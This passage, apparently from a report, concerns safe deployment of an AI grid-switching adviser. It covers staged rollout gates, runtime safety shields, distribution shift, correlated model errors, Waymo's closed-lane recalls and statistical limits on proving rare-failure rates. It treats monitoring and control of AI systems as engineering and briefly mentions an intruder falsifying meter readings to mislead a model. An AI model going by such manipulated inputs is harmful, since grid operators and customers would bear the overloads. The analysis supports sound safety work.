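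Finally, the check must not fail along with the system it checks. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. The grid company would run the shield on a separate computer inside the control network, with separate thermometers. If the adviser and the shield shared a broken thermometer, both would rely on the same wrong reading.

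### A rollout for the switching adviser

A company can combine these safeguards in a staged rollout, which expands a system's reach or authority in steps, with a deployment gate between them. For the early steps, CISA and its partners recommend testing first on equipment built for the purpose, where rough simulations are quick to repeat, and then on more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop (real control equipment connected to a simulated plant). Testing should continue in production only after enough of this work.

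The next step could be shadow mode, in which the adviser receives live data and the company records its recommendations, but nobody acts on them. The 1995 version of Simplex had a similar step. When engineers replaced a piece of software, the new version ran on live data with its output "monitored but not used" until it had settled down. If a switch to several new pieces at once failed, the system could automatically return to the old ones.

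The company could set the gates using a rule from *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which gives an AI system more autonomy only when each aspect of its safety has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person who deals with problems. The table applies this rule to the adviser. The last column shows the source of each stage, but all the criteria and figures are illustrative.

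| Stage | Entry criterion | Stop rule | Way back | Basis for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test bench | The developer delivers a fixed version and lists the conditions missing from its records | Advice that the shield approved causes an overload in an independent simulation | Return the adviser to the developer | CISA |
| Hardware in the loop | No such overload in 10,000 simulated afternoons, 2,000 of them above 35 degrees with two lines out | The shield misses a deliberately bad recommendation or takes over 30 seconds | Return to the test bench | CISA |
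| Shadow mode | The shield blocks all 500 deliberately bad recommendations | The adviser's estimates of spare capacity are wrong by over 50 MW on three days in a month | Cut the data feed | Sha and colleagues |
| Advice with approval | A full summer in shadow mode, and every shift passes a drill without the adviser | One error of over 50 MW, or conditions outside the operating envelope | Blank the screen; operators use their ordinary procedures | CISA |
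| Automatic action in one district | Operators follow 1,000 recommendations over two summers with no overload | Any line above 95 percent of its limit after an automatic action | Lock out automatic control; return to advice with approval | Illustrative |
| Wider use | Two more summers, with at least five days above 35 degrees while a line is out | A serious error in any district | All districts return to advice with approval | Illustrative |

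Under this plan, the adviser runs in shadow mode for one summer, during which the company goes without its help. After that, operators get most of the benefit. Because nobody follows the recommendations that summer, the company can't observe how they would have affected the grid and has to rely on simulation. It can still check the adviser's estimates against the meters every day.

Automatic action is a much larger step than the earlier ones. CISA and its partners advise limiting this kind of control, and Sharma and Pursiainen would require approval for it. The company would also have to give up the one-way link, because a system that operates breakers needs a path into the control network. It could limit that path by accepting commands for only six listed breakers and passing each command through the shield.

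The company could also choose a small district. If harm is proportional to the demand lost, blacking out a district that draws 40 megawatts, about 3 percent of the city's demand, would cost about $150 million instead of $5 billion. The company can rely on that estimate only if engineers have confirmed that the rest of the grid would survive the sudden loss. Even then, it might reasonably decide never to let the AI go beyond giving advice that an operator must approve, because the AI's main value is in finding good options and an operator needs only a minute or two to approve one.

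Before the company returns its breakers to yesterday's positions, the shield has to check that change too, because demand has changed since then and the old positions might overload a line. In the last stage, a serious error in one district stops automatic control everywhere, because districts that share a model are exposed to common-mode failure.

The plan also has to specify who decides. The shift supervisor should be able to stop the adviser alone and at once, while a move to the next stage might need the signatures of the chief engineer and someone outside the project. Lee reports that boards, executives and investors are pushing for adoption and that this puts pressure on testing time. Criteria written before the project starts are harder to relax if it runs late.

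The pressure will probably be greatest at the gate to wider use, which requires hot days with a line out. If the next few summers are mild, the company may have to wait years for such days. It could instead allow automatic control in more districts but only below 35 degrees, since it has seen the adviser work only in those conditions.

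## How AI systems fail when conditions change

The rollout holds the adviser back until it has worked on hot days with a power line out of service, because good advice in mild weather may be weak evidence of good advice in a heatwave. The strength of that evidence depends on what has changed, what the model learned from its records, and perhaps how capable the model is. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so a utility could reasonably suspect that brittleness is a flaw of older software.

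### Four kinds of shift

Let *x* be the information a model receives and *y* the right answer. For the adviser, *x* might be the hour, the city's temperature and the lines out of service, while *y* is the spare capacity on the route through the neighbouring district. P(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and P(*y*∣*x*) is how likely each answer is for a given input. Similarly, P(*y*) is how often each answer occurs, and P(*x*∣*y*) is how likely each input is for a given answer. Researchers classify most distribution shifts by which of these changes.

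| Shift | In symbols | In words | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) changes, P(*y*∣*x*) stays the same | Unfamiliar inputs arrive, but each input still has the same right answer | The city reaches 40 degrees when the records stop at 38; the physics of the lines is the same |
| Label shift | P(*y*) changes, P(*x*∣*y*) stays the same | Some answers become more common, but each still comes with the same signs | In a storm, more of the alarms come from real faults |
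| Concept drift | P(*y*∣*x*) changes | A familiar input now has a different right answer | Households add solar panels, so a sunny afternoon at 35 degrees draws 850 megawatts instead of 1,000 |
| Adversarial shift | *x* becomes *x* + δ, where somebody picks δ to increase the model's error | An attacker alters the input to cause a mistake | An intruder lowers the meter readings on a full route so that it appears to have room |

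Label shift is the least intuitive of these. Suppose a model estimates the probability that an alarm comes from a real fault, and one pattern of signals is ten times as likely with a real fault as with a false alarm. In ordinary weather, 1 percent of alarms are real, so an alarm with this pattern is real about 9 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 99). In a storm, 20 percent of alarms are real, so an alarm with the same pattern is real about 71 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 4). A model tuned to ordinary weather would still output 9 percent, and operators who relied on it would dismiss most of these faults.

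The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. If the adviser receives the neighbouring district's temperature, an unusually hot day there is a covariate shift, and software can flag the unusual reading. If it doesn't, the adviser's inputs may look familiar even though the correct answer has changed, which is concept drift. Adding a thermometer in that district can therefore make the problem detectable.

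### Cues that hold only in the records

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to make its average error on *n* past examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to example *i*, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and *L* measures how bad the difference is. The formula does not depend on why a cue predicts the answer, so a coincidence that holds throughout the records lowers the error as much as a law of physics would.

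Suppose the neighbouring district lies on the coast, and a sea breeze kept it at 30 degrees or below on every hot afternoon in the ten years of records. Each time, its route had 200 megawatts to spare. Two rules fit these afternoons. The first is that the route always has 200 megawatts to spare. The second is that it has 200 megawatts to spare up to 30 degrees, and 12 fewer for every degree above that. Both rules make the same predictions for every afternoon in the records, so the training data give no reason to prefer the second, and the first is simpler. In the heatwave the air is still and the district reaches 40 degrees. The first rule still predicts 200 megawatts, while the second correctly predicts 200 − (12 × 10) = 80.

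The developer needs examples in which the coast is hot, from a simulator or another grid. More examples from breezy afternoons wouldn't help, because they would also fit both rules.

Engineers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) found that models often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. The models could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so a model could guess the diagnosis well by recognising the hospital, but this would not work at hospitals outside the training data.

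The closest real test to the heatwave comes from weather forecasting. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one copy of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. The two copies forecast the world's weather about equally well, but the second didn't extrapolate from the many weaker storms in its training data and couldn't accurately forecast a category 5 storm. Copies that lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin did better, showing some skill with category 5 storms in that basin.

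FourCastNet dates from 2022, and newer weather models may extrapolate better. Still, the result is discouraging for a company that trusts an overall score, because the score barely changed when the model lost its ability to forecast the worst storms. The result for single basins is more hopeful, because it suggests that an adviser might learn about extreme heat from a grid in a hotter region, if that region's utility would share its records.

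Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the problem goes beyond missing examples. Developers typically design AI for uncertainty that statistics can represent, while infrastructure crises involve cascades and surprises that nobody included in the model. A system may then fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The argument is conceptual and has no experimental support, but the adviser's error fits it, since the adviser repeated an earlier response on a day when it was wrong.

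### Why confidence can stay high

Bad advice would be less dangerous if it came with a low confidence score. A model that answers yes or no often computes a number *s* and converts it into a probability with

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

Suppose the sea breeze strengthens as the city heats up, so that in the records the coastal route was more likely to have room on hotter days. A simple model might learn *s* = 0.4 × (*T* − 28), where *T* is the city's temperature. Its estimate of the chance that the route has room is 88 percent at 33 degrees, 98 percent at 38 degrees (the hottest day in the records), and 99 percent at 40 degrees. The model's confidence is highest where it has no examples, because the formula doesn't measure how far an input lies from the training data. Many neural networks behave similarly, though they are more complicated.

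Developers can calibrate a model, which means adjusting its confidence scores until about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. They have to use past data, so the calibration may fail under the same shift that makes the answers wrong. They can also train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and five advisers trained on the same ten years of data might all learn that the route has 200 megawatts to spare.

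### Humanity's First Exam

Current language models are much broader than the invented adviser, and their errors are also far from independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three solved it.

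Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of the four questions in a family four times. This measure is strict, because if a model gets a question right five times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 answers for a family of questions had to be right. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97^16). If the model instead always failed the same 3 percent of questions and always answered the rest correctly, and those questions were scattered at random among families of four, it would pass about 89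 percent of families (0.97^4). The actual average is much closer to 89 percent, so the best models' errors cluster on particular questions.

Retrying therefore helps less than it would if errors were independent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try and right at least once in four tries 97.9 percent of the time. With independent errors, it would have failed all four tries on fewer than one in four million questions, but it did so on about 2 percent. Weaker models gained more from retries because more of their errors were random slips.

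Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced only 11. A utility that uses a second vendor's model to check the first may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it expects. If each model errs independently 3 percent of the time, both will be wrong together in only about one in 1,100 cases, but if they fail on the same cases, the rate could be close to 3 percent.

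A model's success or failure on one question does little to predict how it will do on similar ones. For each of the top 12 models, in 61 to 85 percent of the question families where it failed at all, it had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. By analogy, an AI adviser that handles an outage on the first and third city lines could still mishandle one on the first and fourth.

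Kelly and colleagues chose these questions because models find them hard, so they are not a fair sample of what people ask AI. For every original, at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly, and for every variant, at least one of a slightly larger group had. The scores therefore measure performance on known weak points, and everyday error rates are presumably lower. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. A single person answered 90.8 percent of the originals correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores, and nobody tested people on 16 answers in a row.

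People and models find different things hard. Across 19 categories of skill, models tended to be least accurate where people were most accurate (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. This is some support for having an operator approve the AI adviser's recommendations, provided the operator checks them.

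Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. They matter for a system that inspects drone footage, but less for an adviser that works from meter readings. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, models missed something a careful reader would have noticed. They gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed its key condition, or they accepted a false premise. This error is rarer but more worrying for the control room, because an adviser could make much the same mistake by treating the heatwave as an ordinary hot afternoon.

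The models also didn't reliably signal doubt. Anthropic's models hedged on 39 percent of the questions they failed, Google's on 14 percent and OpenAI's on 7 percent. Since the researchers didn't count how often models hedged when they were right, even the highest figure doesn't establish that hedging is a useful warning of error.

### A learned controller after a line outage

Malik ran a more direct test in simulation by changing the grid after controllers had learned by trial and error on a small network. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. Some controllers had a runtime shield, the separate check that blocks unsafe actions. In one design, a learned policy chose broad goals and a lower layer carried them out.

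| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading (1 is the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Unshielded | 164 | 0.92 |
| Small grid, normal | Shielded | 188 | 0.89 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Unshielded | 50 | 1.21 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Shielded | 158 | 1.14 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Two-level, shielded | 200 | 0.85 |
| Larger grid, no outage reported | Unshielded | 200 | 0.88 |
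| Larger grid, no outage reported | Two-level, shielded | 200 | 0.87 |

With one line gone, the unshielded controller lasted less than a third as long as it normally did. The shield restored most of the lost time, but peak loading still averaged 14 percent above the lines' limits. On a real grid, protective equipment might have disconnected the overloaded lines.

Losing a line makes the task harder as well as less familiar, so brittleness may not explain the whole fall from 164 steps to 50. But the two-level controller survived every run after an outage, so the situation was manageable. The shield blocked this controller's actions an average of once every four runs, compared with about 24 times per run for the simpler controller. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the controller's design rather than the shield.

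The unshielded controller had never trained on the larger grid, yet it survived all 200 steps there with its lines below their limits. This is good evidence that learned controllers don't always fail in new surroundings, although the test included no outage and may just have been easy. In the discussion, Malik nevertheless describes unshielded controllers as failing on both grids, which contradicts the paper's own results.

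The paper's outage results rest on only 20 runs, its controllers could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and its text still contains a drafting note about missing figures. Malik writes that many agents built for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in simulated grid control, do well in ordinary conditions but often fail after rare events or on unfamiliar grids. The small-grid result is consistent with that description, but the experiments didn't include any of those agents.

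### Waymo and the closed lanes

On 11 April 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May, seven drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

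Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June. The return was evidently gradual, because Holt (2026) reported it as news on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

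In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying that cars had entered a construction zone "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

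Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other cities. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes and was still developing a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers says the recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

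The June update didn't remove the problem, and neither Waymo's testing nor its first weeks back on the freeway had revealed this. The spring filing lists 13 entries in 38 days, and the autumn figures amount to 11 in 40 days. These counts don't show whether the update reduced the rate per mile, because neither filing gives the number of freeway miles. If Waymo's cars drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn, the rate fell by more than two-thirds.

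Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, which is the pattern of common-mode failure one would expect from cars that share software.

These incidents are only partly a case of distribution shift. Roadworks are common, and Waymo described the Phoenix closures as planned in advance. Giving a hazard the wrong priority is also partly a design fault, which can occur even in software that isn't trained on data. But every closure has a slightly different arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles, so software that handles the last 13 may still fail on the next one.

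Other Waymo faults from the same year follow a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that in April an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Another car had a collision after following a police officer's directions at an intersection, when the officer was briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal also reports that federal investigators are examining whether a late 2025 update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, since most of the violations came after it. Any one car will rarely encounter these situations, but a large fleet will encounter all of them.

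### Whether newer models are less brittle

Newer models seem less brittle, at least on simple questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7 percent of the families in Humanity's First Exam, and Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent. OpenAI's Astra models rose from 83.4 percent with GPT-6 to 92.4 percent with GPT-6.2. All four models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so a bias toward questions that older models failed can't easily explain the gains.

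Longer reasoning also helps, but unevenly. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual families. More reasoning can correct a procedural mistake, but it can do little about missing information, such as a mug the model never saw or a temperature reading a grid adviser never received.

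Capability and consistency don't always rise together. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored above the flagship Carbon, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Kelly and colleagues also cite research showing that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, improved more slowly in consistency and resistance to small changes than in accuracy. A buyer who looks only at accuracy could therefore overestimate how much safer the latest model is.

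A frontier model might still handle the heatwave better than the invented adviser. It would have learned from engineering texts that heat lowers a line's limit and that sea breezes sometimes fail, so it might ask for the temperature on the coast before recommending the route. But many control-room tools are small predictive models trained only on one company's records, so they lack this knowledge and don't improve when frontier models do. A utility would most want to see a frontier model tested on a grid emergency unlike anything in its training data, but no such test appears to be public. Greater capability seems to reduce brittleness without eliminating it, and the size of the reduction in a control room is unknown.

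### Noticing a shift in use

A brittle AI system that advises operators can still be useful if something detects a change in conditions early enough for them to ignore its advice. How hard it is to detect the change in time depends on the kind of change.

Covariate shift, a change in the inputs a system receives, is the easiest kind of change to detect because software can examine the inputs without knowing the right answers. A simple range check would catch a temperature of 40 degrees if the highest on record were 38. It would miss a new combination of familiar values, such as 36 degrees with two power lines out of service. To catch that, the software could count the past afternoons that were similar in every respect and raise an alarm when there were very few.

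With many inputs, though, most afternoons are unusual in some way. Suppose the adviser has 20 independent inputs and the software flags the most extreme 5 percent of each input's values. All 20 will look normal on only about 36 percent of afternoons (0.95^20), so the alarm will go off on the other 64 percent. Engineers have to choose the few inputs that matter for safety, which requires some idea of what could go wrong.

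Concept drift is harder to detect because the inputs look normal. The company has to compare the adviser's predictions with what happened, and random variation can hide a small change for months. Suppose the prediction of spare capacity is usually off by about 40 megawatts in either direction, and new demand in the district makes it too high by *d* megawatts on average. After *n* days, the random part of the average error has shrunk to about 40/√*n*. For the drift to stand out at twice that level, the company needs

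*n* = (80/*d*)² days.

A drift of 20 megawatts takes 16 days to detect, and a drift of 5 megawatts takes 256 days. This is fast enough for slow changes such as the spread of solar panels, but not for a change that occurs and causes damage within one afternoon.

Label shift often shows up in the mix of inputs, for instance when alarm patterns that usually accompany real faults become several times more common. An intruder who knows the alarm limits can choose false readings that stay inside them, so adversarial shift may not show up at all. The best protection against such an intruder is a second measurement that they can't tamper with.

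A detector can also miss the same things as the system it monitors. Waymo's June update slowed a car when its software detected that it might be in a construction zone, but failing to recognise such zones was one of the original faults. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more when a car enters one. Information about a planned closure can come from outside the car, so it doesn't depend on the car's cameras. The grid company has similar outside information, because the weather forecast and its own outage list would show a day ahead that the afternoon will reach 40 degrees with two lines out.

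## How much testing can prove about rare failures

The company can use a forecast and an outage list to see when the adviser is about to face unfamiliar conditions. To decide how much authority to give the adviser, the company also needs to know how often it gives dangerous advice. Letting the adviser make many recommendations and counting the bad ones works well for an error that occurs once in 50 recommendations. But the errors that matter most on a grid are so rare that even a long test may contain none, and the company then has to work out how much a clean record proves.

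### The rule of three

Suppose each recommendation has the same probability *p* of being dangerous, regardless of the others. The chance that *n* recommendations in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 in 100 or higher, 300 in a row would all be safe at most about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). So a company that sees 300 safe recommendations in a row can conclude that *p* is probably below 1 in 100.

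The same reasoning gives a limit for any *n*. Set the chance of a clean record to 5 percent and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A failure-free test is therefore long enough to show that the rate is below a given limit if a system failing at exactly that limit would fail three times, on average, during the test.

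To show that the adviser makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 recommendations, the company needs about 30,000 recommendations in a row without a dangerous error. At 20 a day, that takes just over four years. If one dangerous error occurs in that time, the company needs about 47,000 recommendations in total, which takes six and a half years.

An adviser that is safer than the target could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 1 in 30,000, a third of the target rate, it would have only a 37 percent chance of making 30,000 recommendations without a dangerous error.

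The target isn't even very strict, since at 20 recommendations a day it allows a dangerous error about every 500 days. The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions such as an emergency shutdown. It sets different failure limits for functions that act at most once a year and for those that act more often or continuously. The table lists these limits alongside the failure-free testing that the rule of three would require at each level.

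| Level | Function that acts rarely: failures must be below | Failure-free uses needed | Function that acts often: failures must be below | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 uses | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 uses | 300 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

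These levels suit the runtime shield better than the adviser, because the shield's only function is safety. The shield checks 20 recommendations a day, so the hourly limits apply. If it gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 checks, it would fail about once in 12,000 hours, which is about eight times the rate that even the lowest level allows.

Testing a shield for 34,000 years is impractical. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another part recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

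### Updates restart the count

The four-year test also works only if the adviser stays the same throughout. If the developer updates it every quarter, each version makes only about 1,820 recommendations. The best limit the company can claim from a clean record is then 3/1,820, or about 1 in 600, however many years it waits. With one update a year, the limit improves to about 1 in 2,400.

Even when an update changes very little, the company needs separate grounds for believing that it did no harm before carrying the old record over. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. The most direct way to get those grounds is to run the new version for a long time. If another firm can change the underlying model without notice, which Lee and colleagues describe as common, the company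 can't tell when its count went back to zero.

### Why a clean record may not cover the heatwave

Even 30,000 safe recommendations from an unchanged adviser may provide no evidence about how it performs in extreme heat. If one recommendation in 50,000 falls on a very hot afternoon with two lines out, and the adviser is always wrong on those afternoons and never wrong otherwise, its overall error rate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the 1 in 10,000 target. It would have a 55 percent chance of passing the four-year test. A company that then concluded the adviser met the target would be right, but the adviser would still recommend the overload the first time those conditions occurred.

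Suppose summers get hotter and repairs fall behind, so that these conditions account for one recommendation in 1,000. The error rate rises to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the company believed it had established, even though the adviser has not changed. The rule of three holds only if conditions occur in the same proportions in use as in the test. Distribution shift violates that assumption, and a longer test under the old proportions would not have helped.

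A company can at least avoid misjudging its record by counting recommendations separately for each set of operating conditions. If 60 of the 30,000 recommendations came on afternoons above 35 degrees with one line out, the upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions is 3/60, or 5 percent. If none came on such afternoons with two lines out, the company can't set a limit for those conditions from its record.

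The trials also have to be independent, but 20 recommendations made on the same day share the same weather and outages. If they tend to be all right or all wrong together, the company has in effect run 1,500 one-day trials, and has shown only that the recommendations go wrong on fewer than 1 day in 500.

### What aviation engineers worked out in 1993

Aviation ran into these limits long before machine learning, when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. An engineer testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

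Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could demonstrate the target failure rate faster by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experimental program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

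Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure grew about 3.6-fold, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

They also derived a result that is easier to remember than the rule of three. Someone with no prior opinion about a program, who watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failure, should put the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failure at

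*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After four years without a failure, the adviser has about a 94 percent chance of running without one for the next three months and an even chance of doing so for another four years. To claim even odds that software will run for a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run that long without failing, or start with a strong belief that it is good. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who could test for only 1,000 hours and wanted to claim even odds of a million more without failure had to believe in those odds before testing began.

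### Road deaths and Waymo's miles

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made a similar calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before their release.

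Engineers still argue about the calculation. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that it takes no account of either 1993 paper. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, called it dated because researchers have since found many further reasons to doubt that driving that many miles would establish acceptable safety.

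Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Waymo was not at fault, but its own crash comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Counting that death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

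The RAND benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including freeways and motorcycles, so it doesn't match Waymo's city driving. A strict count of Waymo's miles would have restarted with every software update.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is far stronger. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But at the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, so even no deaths in Waymo's crashes would barely have been enough to show an improvement.

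Waymo collected nearly all this evidence after it had started carrying passengers. A utility that wants proof before deployment can't do the same, and it has only one control room to collect evidence from. If 50 utilities ran the same fixed version and shared their records, they could collect 30,000 recommendations in a month. But the resulting limit on the failure rate would apply to the average of the 50 grids, and the rate on one coastal grid that depends on a sea breeze could be much higher.

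### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers may still be able to justify a belief in a low failure rate, but they need more than a count of successes, and anything they add relies on an assumption of its own.

The developer's history can also provide evidence about a new system. If a company has built ten similar systems and all ten met their targets, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives an observer with no other information an 11/12 chance that the eleventh will too. That leaves an 8 percent chance that it will miss its target, and it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini thought a good history and a clean test together justified more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Compliance with a standard is also limited evidence. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011)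 called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a finished system.

A company might instead split the claim between two components and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the two fail independently. If they do, and the adviser gives dangerous advice once in 100 times and the shield misses one dangerous recommendation in 100, only one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. A few hundred trials of each component would be enough to support the figures. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If the adviser errs mainly in extreme heat, and the shield misses half of the dangerous recommendations made in those conditions,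 about one recommendation in 200 is dangerous and gets through.

Bayesian statistics can combine judgement with test results. An engineer assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in. Few engineers can honestly assign probabilities across the whole range, so in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who states only a claim and a level of confidence in it. A conservative method assumes the worst about anything the expert has not specified.

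An engineer may be 99 percent confident that at most 1 in 10,000 of the adviser's recommendations is dangerous. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 99 percent chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 1 percent chance that every recommendation is dangerous. The chance that the next recommendation is dangerous is then about 1 in 99, almost entirely because of the 1 percent chance that they all are.

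Testing quickly rules out the most extreme failure rates, since an adviser that is always wrong would fail its first trial. The next table assumes the adviser has made 3,000 recommendations, or 150 days' worth, without a dangerous error. Before the test, reviewers stated only how confident they were that it had no dangerous flaw within its operating envelope.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no flaw | Worst-case chance that the next recommendation is dangerous |
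|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,800 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,700 |

If the company starts out 50 percent confident that the system is flawless, the average chance of an error falls below 1 in 10,000 after a tenth of the testing that the rule of three requires, though this is a slightly weaker claim than a 95 percent limit. The method can therefore save years, but only for a company with good reason to think that the system may be flawless. That is believable for a shield of a few hundred lines, but much harder to believe of a model that learned from ten years of records with no examples of heat and outages together. The test conditions still have to match the conditions in use.

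### Simulated heatwaves and proofs

Simulation is the grid company's most promising option, because it can produce rare conditions on demand. If one recommendation in 50,000 falls on a very hot afternoon with two lines out, the company would have to wait about 20,000 years to see 3,000 such cases. A simulator can generate all 3,000. If the adviser handles them all safely, its error rate in these conditions is below 1 in 1,000, and these conditions add at most 1 in 50 million to its overall error rate.

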